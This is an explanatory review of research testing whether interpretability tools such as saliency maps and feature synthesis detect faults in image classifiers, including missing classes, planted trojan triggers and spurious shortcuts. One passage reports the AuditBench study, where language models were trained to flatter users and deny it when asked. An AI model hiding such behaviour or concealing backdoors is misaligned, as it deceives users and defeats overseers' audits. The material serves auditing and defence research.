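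The published formula does not specify whether a reference model's average includes its distance to itself, which is zero. With twelve reference models, including it would lower their averages by a twelfth. A thirteenth normal model has no such zero in its average, so it would typically score about 1.09, compared with 1.00 for the reference models. The rule would then flag both normal and abnormal models more readily, so missing an abnormal model would be stronger evidence against a method.

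### What the methods flagged

The methods detected nearly all the stark anomalies, such as adversarial training and shape bias. With LPIPS, no method detected the blurred-face model or any of the three missing-class models.

The appendix reports some exceptions with other distance measures. Guided backpropagation flagged one of the three missing-class models, and in one case Guided Grad-CAM did too. Caricatures from one layer flagged the blurred-face model.

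Guided backpropagation's success in detecting a missing class is surprising, since its maps barely depend on the final layer. It may have succeeded because its maps vary so little between normal networks. For example, if the reference models' average distances all lay between 0.050 and 0.052, a model at 0.054 would count as abnormal, although nobody looking at the maps could see the difference. The Guided Grad-CAM result adds little independent evidence, because that method uses the guided backpropagation map.

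The caricature result makes more sense, because training on blurred faces probably changes the feature extractor, which caricatures depend on. But the result comes from one of seven layers in one model.

Chance could also explain all of the exceptions. If a method cannot detect a fault, the faulty model is like a thirteenth normal model and has about a 1 in 13 chance of getting the highest score and being flagged. The four map methods and seven caricature layers give eleven kinds of picture, so the three missing-class models provide 33 tests for each distance. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 flags in those tests, plus 0.8 on average for the blurred-face model. There were no more exceptions than that. Because the tests share models and images, they are not independent, so one distance could easily produce no flags and another several.

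### How much three models can show

An inability to detect a missing class would also explain the main result. If the three tests were independent, a method with no such ability would miss all three models that lack a class with probability (12/13)³, or 79%. The tests share the same twelve reference models, so they are not independent. Allowing for this gives 80%, because among 15 models with no real differences, the highest scorer is a reference model 12 times in 15.

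A method that sometimes works could also have missed all three classes. One that detects half of all missing classes would do so 12.5% of the time, and one that detects 30% would do so 34% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero detections out of three rules out only detection rates above 63%.

The rule also makes small effects hard to detect, because it flags a model only if it scores higher than all twelve normal models. Suppose that normal models' scores follow a bell curve and that a missing class raises the score by one standard deviation. The rule would then flag a missing-class model only about 29% of the time, and would miss all three such models in more than a third of experiments. With more missing-class models, the researchers could have compared their average score with that of the normal models, which would reveal such a shift even if no single model stood out.

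Denain and Steinhardt argue that their test was easy because the reference models are so alike. In practice, the models available for comparison will usually differ in training settings or design, and this variation makes a fault harder to notice. Suppose the distances between the reference models in the earlier example were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The most unusual of them would have an average distance of 0.45, so the method would no longer flag the model at 0.42.

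This argument is a persuasive warning about using the methods. If they can't find a missing class when everything else is held constant, they are unlikely to find one in an unfamiliar model with poorly matched references. But the argument doesn't make the estimate from three models more precise, and better statistics might reveal a weak signal. The study does establish that none of the five methods, used in this way, gives a strong and dependable sign of a missing class.

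### What the design leaves untested

Reference models help only if they do not share the fault. If a developer's whole collection of photographs lacks a certain kind of backpack, twelve networks trained on it will have the same gap as the suspect model. The suspect model will then score close to 1, because the method only detects differences between it and the reference models.

All the models were ResNet-50s, so the results may not apply to newer designs. Vision transformers divide the image into patches that exchange information through attention, and they usually replace the ReLU with a smoother function. Guided backpropagation relies on the ReLU, so it would have to be redefined for these models. The older methods in the study were widely used and worth testing, but their failure doesn't prove that a method designed to compare models would also fail.

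The choice of target class probably mattered more. Maps of the top predicted class almost never use an empty slot's weights, so the test could not show whether maps for that slot look abnormal.

The study also did not include the most familiar kind of feature visualisation, in which software adjusts an image to make one class's logit as high as possible. For an ordinary class, the image often contains recognisable parts of the object. The calculation of how training changes an empty slot's weights suggests a different result for that slot. If all its weights are negative and the features cannot be, the logit is highest when every feature is zero, so the software would look for an image that activates the features as little as possible. A real slot starts with random weights and may keep some positive ones, so its image would probably still activate some features. Researchers could easily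 test this on the released models if those models kept the slot.

### Planting faults to test the tools

Researchers now often test interpretability methods by training a network with a known fault and checking whether the method reveals it. When a fault arises on its own, they rarely know the correct explanation, so it is hard to distinguish from one that is merely convincing.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in an ImageNet ResNet-50. A trojan, or backdoor, is a learned link between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". The researchers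 planted the trojans by training an existing network for two more passes over the data, with a small share of the images altered or relabelled (1 in every 3,000 for the patches and styles).

The first experiment tested 16 methods that produce explanation maps. It gave them a large advantage because every image already contained the trigger patch. The researchers measured how closely each map matched the area the patch covered. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

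The second experiment used tools that synthesise images and need no examples of the trigger. For each trojan and each of nine tools, 100 people looked at ten synthesised pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, people chose correctly 47% of the time on average. With ordinary feature visualisation of the target class, they chose correctly 37% of the time when a small network generated the image, but only 12% when the software adjusted the image's frequencies instead. Whether the pictures were useful therefore depended on how the image was generated, even with the same classifier and the same logit.

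The type of trigger made an even larger difference. These are the results for people who saw the pictures from all nine tools together:

| Trigger | Share of people who chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Patches | 35% to 73% |
| Ordinary objects | 45% to 96% |
| Styles | 4% to 12% |

A style is more like a data regime than a patch is, because it affects the whole image and has no specific location for a heatmap to mark. The poor results for styles are therefore a bad sign for detecting unseen data regimes. The comparison is loose, however, because a network with a style trojan has learned a strong response to the style, whereas a network that meets an unseen data regime has had no suitable training for it.

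The same difference makes missing classes harder to detect than trojans in general. Training puts a trojan into the weights, and a synthesis tool can search for an image that triggers it, whereas a missing class leaves no such response to trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because the link between trigger and answer tends to be unusually strong.

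A later competition, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), improved on these results. Entrants could use any method to identify four secret triggers in the trojaned network. Two of the five entries found all four, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Style triggers still could not be identified.

TextCAVs, one of the two successful entries, translated the name of a concept, such as "carrot", into a direction in the network's internal activity, then calculated how much a step in that direction would change the logit of a given class. It repeated this for a long list of words and compared the results with those of a normal ImageNet network to find the words that affected only the trojaned one. The other successful entry, an image generator called RFLA-Gen2, also used differences between the trojaned network and a normal one.

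Comparison with a normal network can therefore work well, even with a single reference model, if the method measures something relevant to the fault. These methods also had the advantage of examining a particular target class for an unwanted link, whereas Denain and Steinhardt's methods had to flag a model from pictures of random images. The competition did not include a missing class, so it is still unknown whether TextCAVs could find one. An empty "backpack" slot might respond weakly to the word "backpack", so this would be worth checking.

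### Newer tests

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also compares a classifier's maps with those of a better-trained model. It deals with classifiers that use a sensitive attribute of the people in the images as a shortcut to the label. Its method, OSCAR, compares maps from three networks: the suspect classifier, one trained on the same task with labels balanced across groups, and one trained to predict the attribute itself. The third network is useful because it shows what the suspect classifier's maps would look like if that classifier relied on the shortcut, whereas Denain and Steinhardt's reference models can show only that a map is unusual. However, the auditor has to name the attribute in advance and collect balanced data, and someone who had balanced data could simply measure accuracy for each group.

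Maps over test images can miss a fault in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example in which a network had learned a planted shortcut, associating a red patch with one of its classes. The network mistook a sheep for a cow in a photograph without the patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but it could not show a patch that was not in the photograph. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to influential training images and marking the parts of those images that mattered. This method would help only indirectly with a missing class, because the influential images would come from similar classes and an investigator would have to notice that none of them showed the right object.

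Much of the newer work on planted faults concerns language models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to deny them when asked. An automated investigator examined each model with various sets of tools. It identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which generated many varied prompts and collected the answers, raised this to more than 50%. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave mixed results and helped mainly on the easier models.

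The researchers found that models were much easier to audit if they had learned the planted behaviour from synthetic documents rather than from example conversations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also raises the concern that results on such benchmarks depend on how a behaviour was planted, and adds that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. This criticism applies to the trojans, which came from a short round of extra training on altered data. It applies less to the missing-class models, because such gaps also arise in practice when a class is left out of the training data.

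Unlike Denain and Steinhardt's study, these benchmarks also compare a tool that looks inside the model with an investigator who sees only its answers. *Pando* (2026) makes this comparison especially strict by giving every investigator the same ten questions and answers from a language model trained to follow a known decision rule. Some investigators also receive an interpretability tool's output for those ten questions. All then predict the model's answers to new questions, so any advantage has to come from the tool.

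Submitting inputs to a model and reading its outputs can be enough to reveal quite rare faults. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models that predict death or dependency in patients. A language model then searched for the flaws by submitting invented cases. Eight of the flaws each reversed the effect of one variable. The language model found seven of them in all three of its attempts, including one that changed the prediction for only 1% of the training patients, though by a large amount. It never found the eighth, which affected 18% of patients but changed their predictions less. A simple audit script found all eight.

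## Testing whether the pictures reveal the affected images

The 50 random images in the detection test probably included few or none from the missing class. Denain and Steinhardt's second experiment, on localisation, deliberately includes images from that class and tests whether the pictures can be used to identify them.

### Ranking 80 images

For each anomaly, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 abnormal images, which the anomaly should affect, and 40 normal ones, and ranked all 80 by anomaly score. They used the AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two groups.

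For a missing class, the abnormal images were photographs of that class. The suspect model misclassifies all of them, so the pictures have a difference in behaviour to reveal.

For the model trained on blurred faces, the abnormal images were photographs of harmonicas that also contained faces. This choice favours the methods, because blurring tended to reduce accuracy more in classes where faces cover more of the object, and Yang and colleagues calculated that faces cover on average 29% of the box around a harmonica. A photograph of a dog with a small human face in the background would be a harder test.

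The localisation test is also easier than the detection test because it compares images within one model. In the detection test, a quirk of training that raises all of a model's anomaly scores equally could hide a fault, but it does not change the ranking of the 80 images in the localisation test.

### Results for missing classes

The three missing classes were Welsh springer spaniels, backpacks and academic gowns. Each has one AUROC value for each of the four map methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) and seven caricature layers, making 33 in total. These values average about 0.55, and only two exceed 0.70. Both are for the spaniel, where Grad-CAM reached 0.81 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.74.

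The spaniel result is the reverse of what Denain and Steinhardt expected. They thought this class would be the hardest, because ImageNet has many dog breeds and a network trained without one of them still learns a lot about dogs.

To judge these numbers, we need to know how much an AUROC varies by chance. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives the usual approximation. If the scores carry no information, the AUROC follows a bell curve with mean 1/2 and variance

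(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 40 images in each, the variance is 81/19,200, or 0.0042, and the standard error is its square root, 0.065. About 95% of chance results therefore fall between 0.37 and 0.63. Denain and Steinhardt's narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6 would exclude about 12% of chance results, or four of the 33.

Among 33 results, one or two should fall outside the 95% range by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the upper limit has to rise from 0.63 to about 0.71. Only the two spaniel results are above that limit. By this formula, guessing would produce a score of 0.81 or more about once in a million tests, and 0.74 or more about once in 9,000. But the two results are not independent, because Guided Grad-CAM uses the Grad-CAM heatmap.

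The average of 0.55 is harder to interpret because the 33 results are not independent. The eleven results for each class come from the same model and the same 80 photographs. If all 33 were independent, the standard error of the average would be only 0.011, and 0.55 would be strong evidence of a weak signal. If the eleven results for each class always rose and fell together, there would in effect be only three tests. The standard error would then be about 0.04, and an average of 0.55 would be unremarkable. Without the two spaniel results, the average is about 0.54.

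### How useful a score of 0.81 would be

Even the best result would not help an investigator much in a realistic search. ImageNet's validation set has 50 Welsh springer spaniels among 50,000 images. If the anomaly scores of the spaniels and the normal images follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.81 means the average spaniel scores 1.24 standard deviations above the average normal image. A threshold that flags 5% of the normal images would flag about 2,500 of them and about 17 of the 50 spaniels, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images would show the missing breed.

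Averaging the scores over the images of each class might make the spaniels stand out much more clearly. But that requires class labels, and if labels are available, measuring the accuracy for each class is a simpler test.

A much simpler comparison might do as well as Grad-CAM. The reference models were trained on the missing class, so an investigator could ignore the pictures and just check whether the suspect model's answer differs from their most common answer. Suppose the answers differ for 80% of the missing-class images and 20% of the others. These are guesses, but the first is reasonable because the suspect model never gives the right answer and the reference models usually do. Counting ties as half, the AUROC would be

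0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80.

This comparison would also suggest what is missing, because the reference models would repeatedly predict "Welsh springer spaniel" for images that the suspect model never labels that way. It should work just as well for backpacks and academic gowns, for which the pictures worked poorly.

### Results for blurred faces

On the harmonica photographs, the four map methods scored between 0.76 and 0.87. All four scores were well above the range expected from chance, even after correction for the number of tests. Yet in the main detection test, none of these methods flagged this model as abnormal.

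Both results can be true because the two tests used different images. Only about 17% of ImageNet images contain a face, so the model should have behaved normally on most of the 50 random images in the detection test. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations between the average scores of abnormal and normal images. If every image with a face were affected that strongly, the average score over the 50 images would rise by 0.17 × 1.2, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A rise that small might not put the model's score above those of all twelve reference models.

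The real rise was probably smaller, since most faces in ImageNet affect the classifier's output less than a face behind a harmonica does. Yang and colleagues grouped classes by how much of the image was blurred. Top-five accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in classes where blurring covered less than 1% of the image, and by 4 points where it covered at least 8%.

A method can fail to flag a model on random images and still pick out the affected images once the sample includes enough of them. This is useful to an investigator who already suspects a particular data regime, but much less useful to one who has no idea what is missing. For example, someone worried about faces could collect photographs with and without faces and compare the scores.

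### Whether the subject of the photographs matters

The abnormal images for a missing class all show the same kind of object, and the normal images must show something else, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in whether the model was trained on them. The harmonica photographs raise the same concern because they are unusually alike. Some of the difference in anomaly scores might appear even with a normal model.

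The anomaly score partly corrects for this, since an image does not score highly just because normal models disagree about it. But the correction only equalises average scores, and the AUROC depends on the order of individual scores. Suppose a normal model always scores 1.0 on spaniels, while on other images it scores 0.9 three times out of four and 1.3 otherwise. Both groups average 1.0, but a random spaniel scores higher than a random other image in 75% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 even though nothing is wrong with the model.

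One normal network might also respond to spaniels a little differently from the others because of its random seed. All 40 spaniel scores would then shift together, but the standard error formula assumes that the 80 scores are independent. The true range of chance results may therefore be wider than 0.37 to 0.63, and the one-in-a-million probability given for the spaniel result is too low.

To test whether the missing class caused the AUROC of 0.81, the researcher could treat one of the twelve normal reference models as the suspect and compare it with the other eleven on the same 80 images. Repeating this for each reference model would give twelve AUROC values for models with no fault. If these values clustered around 0.5, the missing class would be the likely cause. If they were around 0.7, most of the effect would come from the photographs.

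Another good check would be to run the spaniel images through the model trained without backpacks, since that model was trained on spaniels. Neither check requires new training, because Denain and Steinhardt released the models' weights, the images, the pictures and the anomaly scores.

For blurred faces, harmonica photographs without a visible face would be useful as the normal images. Blurring the faces in the original photographs would be a worse control, because the reference models were not trained on blurred faces. A high anomaly score might then come from unusual behaviour in the reference models rather than in the suspect model.

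Most of the missing-class tests also compared one kind of object with other images, and their scores stayed fairly close to 0.5, so a shared subject alone does not usually produce scores of around 0.8. Harmonicas could still be an exception. The agreement between the four map methods does not rule this out, because all four used the same photographs and the same model.

### Why faces were easier than most missing classes

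The results suggest that changes in the predicted class are not the main cause. Such changes could alter the maps, because if the suspect model answers "mailbag" where the reference models answer "backpack", their maps explain different classes. But a missing-class model gives a wrong answer for every abnormal image, while the blurred-face model presumably still recognises many harmonicas. If changed answers were enough to produce unusual maps, the missing-class test should have been easier.

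A better explanation is that maps for different classes often look much the same. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested whether explanation methods can distinguish between competing class labels for the same image. Many widely used methods produced nearly identical maps whichever label they were explaining, across several convolutional networks and data sets. A map for "mailbag" may therefore mark the backpack much as a map for "backpack" would. The test did not involve networks with a missing class, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

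Cai and colleagues' experiment with a new final layer suggests that the feature extractor may also be almost unchanged. This would explain why caricatures did poorly on all three missing classes. Researchers could test this directly by fitting a new final layer to each of the released missing-class models.

Shared features do not explain why the spaniel was the exception, since a dog breed should share more features with other classes than a backpack does. It may matter that Grad-CAM uses the final layer's weights directly, but it also does so for backpacks and academic gowns.

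Differences between the reference models might explain the rest. A dog often fills the photograph, so the reference models may produce very similar maps of it, while a photograph of a backpack may also contain a person and a landscape that the models treat differently from one another. Suppose the missing class adds 0.04 to the distance between maps for both spaniels and backpacks. If the reference models' maps are typically 0.08 apart for spaniels and 0.20 apart for backpacks, the anomaly scores are 0.12/0.08 = 1.5 and 0.24/0.20 = 1.2, so the same change would be easier to spot in a spaniel. This explanation is speculative, but the released pictures would be enough to check it.

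For blurred faces, the obvious explanation is that a clear face is a visible, local cue. The suspect model had no sharp eyes or mouths in its training data, so its response to that region may differ whichever class the map explains. Yang and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps of harmonicas and masks fit this idea. The maps marked the object in the original photographs, but when the faces were blurred, the network misclassified the images and the maps marked the wrong region. These are selected examples, and they show the effect of blurring a face, not of showing a clear face to a network trained on blurred ones.

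Denain and Steinhardt found that the methods generally failed to pick out the images that cause abnormal behaviour, even those with a visible backdoor trigger.

It is also unclear how much blurring changes the features a network learns. Yang and colleagues took networks trained on original or blurred images and trained them further on new tasks. The two kinds of network performed about equally well, even at recognising attributes of faces such as smiling. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn face features only during the further training. If so, the blurred-face model could lack those features at first and still catch up later. But ordinary ImageNet training may teach a network little about faces, in which case missing face features would be a weak explanation for the high scores.

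Comparing photographs with faces of different sizes and positions would help separate these possibilities. If the visible cue matters, anomaly scores should rise as a clear face covers more of the object, and the suspect model's map should differ from the reference maps mainly on the face.

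## What people conclude from maps of a faulty model

Denain and Steinhardt compared pictures by computer. In practice, a person usually looks at a few maps and judges whether the model seems sound. This can work only if a faulty model's maps look different from a normal model's and people take the difference as a sign of a fault.

### Maps from models trained on other images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested an extreme case, in which a network is given a kind of image it was never trained on. They used 15 explanation methods to compute maps for 190 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared the maps from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST with those from three other networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on photographs of birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet.

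They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which also appeared in the random-weight tests. SSIM compares two images through small windows. If x and y are the same window in the two images, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, then

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The second measure, rank correlation, sorts the pixels of each map by importance and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

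| Method | Measure | Digits network | Birds-and-dogs network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | SSIM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | SSIM | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | SSIM | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

By SSIM, the ImageNet network gave the least similar maps for 12 of the 15 methods, although Adebayo and colleagues single it out as giving especially similar ones. Its design may be part of the reason. It was a VGG-16, while the digits network and the birds-and-dogs network had the same layers as the Fashion-MNIST network.

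Two maps can look alike and still have a rank correlation near zero, because the measure gives every pixel equal weight. Suppose one map has five pixels with the values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, and another has 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.90. Both look like one bright pixel on a black background, and their SSIM is above 0.99. Their rank correlation is 0, because the four dark pixels are in reverse order.

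A statistic can therefore detect a difference that people miss by eye, although the difference may lie in pixels that hardly matter. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the training data, because Adebayo and colleagues report no comparison between two Fashion-MNIST networks that differ only in their random seed. The rankings of two such networks might disagree almost as much. The test does show that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a network was trained on that kind of image.

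Another of their tests gave a similar result for faulty labels. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs after swapping the labels of 10% of the training images. For every method, the maps of a mislabelled image closely resembled those from a network trained on the same image with the correct label (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99).

### Deciding whether a model is ready for sale

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. For each question, participants saw photographs of four dogs with the model's predicted breeds and explanation maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

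The model was a ResNet-50 trained on ten breeds, with one normal version and several faulty ones. The maps were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. In one condition, the model was normal but the photographs showed breeds absent from its training data. People did not recommend the model in this condition, and they cited its wrong labels rather than the maps. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map.

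People also judged the model by the labels it gave when it had been trained on random labels (median ratings of 1 or 2) or had a randomised final layer. The maps influenced ratings more when the labels it gave were correct. One faulty model was trained on photographs that always showed each breed against the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees, and the test photographs kept those backgrounds. Most people noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected. The median rating fell from 4 to 2 with plain gradients and SmoothGrad, but some people still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the faulty model's average rating was slightly higher than the normal model's (3.05 compared with 2.81).

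The unfamiliar breeds were outside the model's label set, so every prediction for them had to be wrong. A model with a missing class also mislabels nearly every image of that class, and people who recognise the object would probably reject the model for the same reason. But they would need to see such an image, and a small random sample of ImageNet photographs would probably include none.

People would also need to know the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues warn that participants may have relied on the labels because they were familiar with dogs, and might behave differently on a task they had no expertise in. Nobody judged the models without maps, so the study cannot show whether the maps helped participants beyond what they learned from the labels.

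### Looking for an unknown fault

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined what happens when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, so that the network learned to use it as a shortcut. The tasks were estimating bone age from X-rays of hands, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten dog breeds.

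A network counted as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to the affected class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. The "cause-for-concern measure" is the SSIM between a faulty network's map and a normal network's map of the same image, when the image does not contain the signal. A high value means the two maps are similar, so someone looking at the faulty network's maps of ordinary images would have little reason to suspect a fault.

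| Signal | Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Bone age | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Knee | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | Dogs | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Blur | Bone age | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| | Knee | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| | Dogs | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. But on their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Of the 24 values, 16 are weak, so most of the faulty networks' maps looked rather different from the normal networks' maps. Only guided backpropagation clearly fits the conclusion, and its maps barely depend on the final layer anyway.

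A low value does not prove that the maps reveal the fault either, since two normal networks may differ just as much. The researchers trained five networks of each kind with different random seeds, so they could have compared normal networks with each other, but they do not report this comparison. Without it, the cause-for-concern values are not very strong evidence for either side.

The maps also gave false alarms. When an image contained the tag, even a normal network's map resembled one that marked only the tag, with an SSIM between 0.41 and 0.81, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network relied on the tag. For blur, the maps were poor even when the investigator knew what to look for. A faulty network's map of a blurred image had an SSIM of only 0.13 to 0.35 with the ideal map, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag.

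Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate models on the same five-point scale, after telling only some of them about possible spurious signals. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for how strongly a class responds to named concepts (a method called TCAV), or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

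| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and had concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Maps had some effect on people who knew nothing about the signals. Their median rating of the faulty model was 3 with maps and 4 without, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose testers were that undecided might well sell the model.

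A shortcut can show up in maps of ordinary images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to rely on a marker in one corner of the image. Its accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. In images without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. A viewer who saw several maps highlight the same empty corner could become suspicious.

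### How much of this applies to a missing class

A missing class leaves no tag, stripe or marker in any image, so there is no suspicious spot for a map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to test a suspected signal by taking images that contain it and mapping them for the class linked to that signal. The closest equivalent would be to map images of the suspected missing class for that class's own output, but checking the model's accuracy on those images would be enough.

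The cause-for-concern measure is more relevant because it uses images that the fault does not directly affect. An investigator who maps random photographs with a model that has no backpack class is also working with such images.

A missing class should in one respect be easier for people to find than a shortcut, because it produces wrong labels, which the 54 quality testers were good at noticing. A shortcut can make the predictions correct on the images that contain the signal, leaving the map as the only clue. The results for blur and style trojans suggest that an unseen data regime may be hard for people to find.

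### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people cannot see it. They first criticised the cause-for-concern measure by testing it on artificial heatmaps. Some showed a planted stripe as clearly as a heatmap could, and others were pure noise. The measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished the two.

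Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier, which receives one map and has to decide whether it came from a faulty or a normal network. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest average cross-entropy that such a classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − D_JS.

Here D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the maps of faulty networks and the maps of normal ones. It is 0 if the two sets of maps have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Since real classifiers often fell well short of this limit, Cardozo and colleagues instead used accuracy as the score, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

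For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The images came from dSprites, a set of flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a set of rendered scenes. These are its accuracies with Integrated Gradients maps, where "unaffected images" are images of other classes without the signal:

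| Signal | dSprites: all images | dSprites: unaffected images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For unaffected images, Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a fault in the 3dshapes maps, yet the classifier was almost always right. Even an accuracy of 0.59 could be useful, because an investigator can compute many maps. A majority vote over 50 maps would be right about 90% of the time if the errors were independent, although maps from the same network probably share some errors.

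This weakens the case that the maps contain nothing useful, and Denain and Steinhardt's distance measure may have missed a real signal. But the classifier had a great advantage because it learned from 140 networks whose condition the researchers knew, and every faulty one had the same fault as the networks in the test. The researchers did not specify the signal, but an investigator who could train 70 networks with the right fault would already know what the fault was.

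A fairer test for missing classes would train the second classifier on maps from networks that each lack a different class, then test it on maps from networks that lack other classes. Success would mean that missing classes share a recognisable effect. The toy images are another reason for caution, because a network that separates a few simple shapes may vary much less between training runs than an ImageNet classifier does.

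### Newer studies of people and maps

People are not very good at judging a model's accuracy from maps. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed maps from an ordinary ResNet-50 to 166 people, most of whom had little experience with such maps. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

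| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong decisions about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

LIME finds the important parts of an image by hiding different parts and recording how the output changes. People trusted the classifier about equally whichever maps they saw, although Grad-CAM led to somewhat better estimates. The study had no group without maps, but on single images, people might have done better by always answering "correct" than they did with the maps. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so that answer would have been wrong only about 25% of the time if the chosen images were typical.

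People whose estimates of accuracy were off by 18 points could still tell a class with 75% accuracy from a missing class, which has 0% accuracy. But Kares and colleagues did not include a missing class, and the errors could be much larger there. If the maps for a missing class highlight the object, as they often would, people may well assume that the network recognises it.

Some studies measure how much people trust a model rather than whether they can find its faults. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students looked at gradient maps from three differently trained networks and rated whether each map made them trust the classification. High trust is desirable only if the classification is correct.

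Maps can also make people more critical. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a study of 85 healthcare practitioners who examined chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Written explanations led them to rely on the advice too much, and adding heatmaps reduced this overreliance. The comparison was with persuasive text, so it does not show that a heatmap alone would reveal a fault.

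The most recent evidence on an unseen data regime comes from X-rays taken at new hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Some failures were severe. With its original decision threshold, the convolutional network detected 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the first hospital and less than 1% at Stanford.

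The researchers calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, without having radiologists judge the maps. They divided the chest's share of the map's heat by its share of the image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heat, the score is 1.6. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and incorrect findings.

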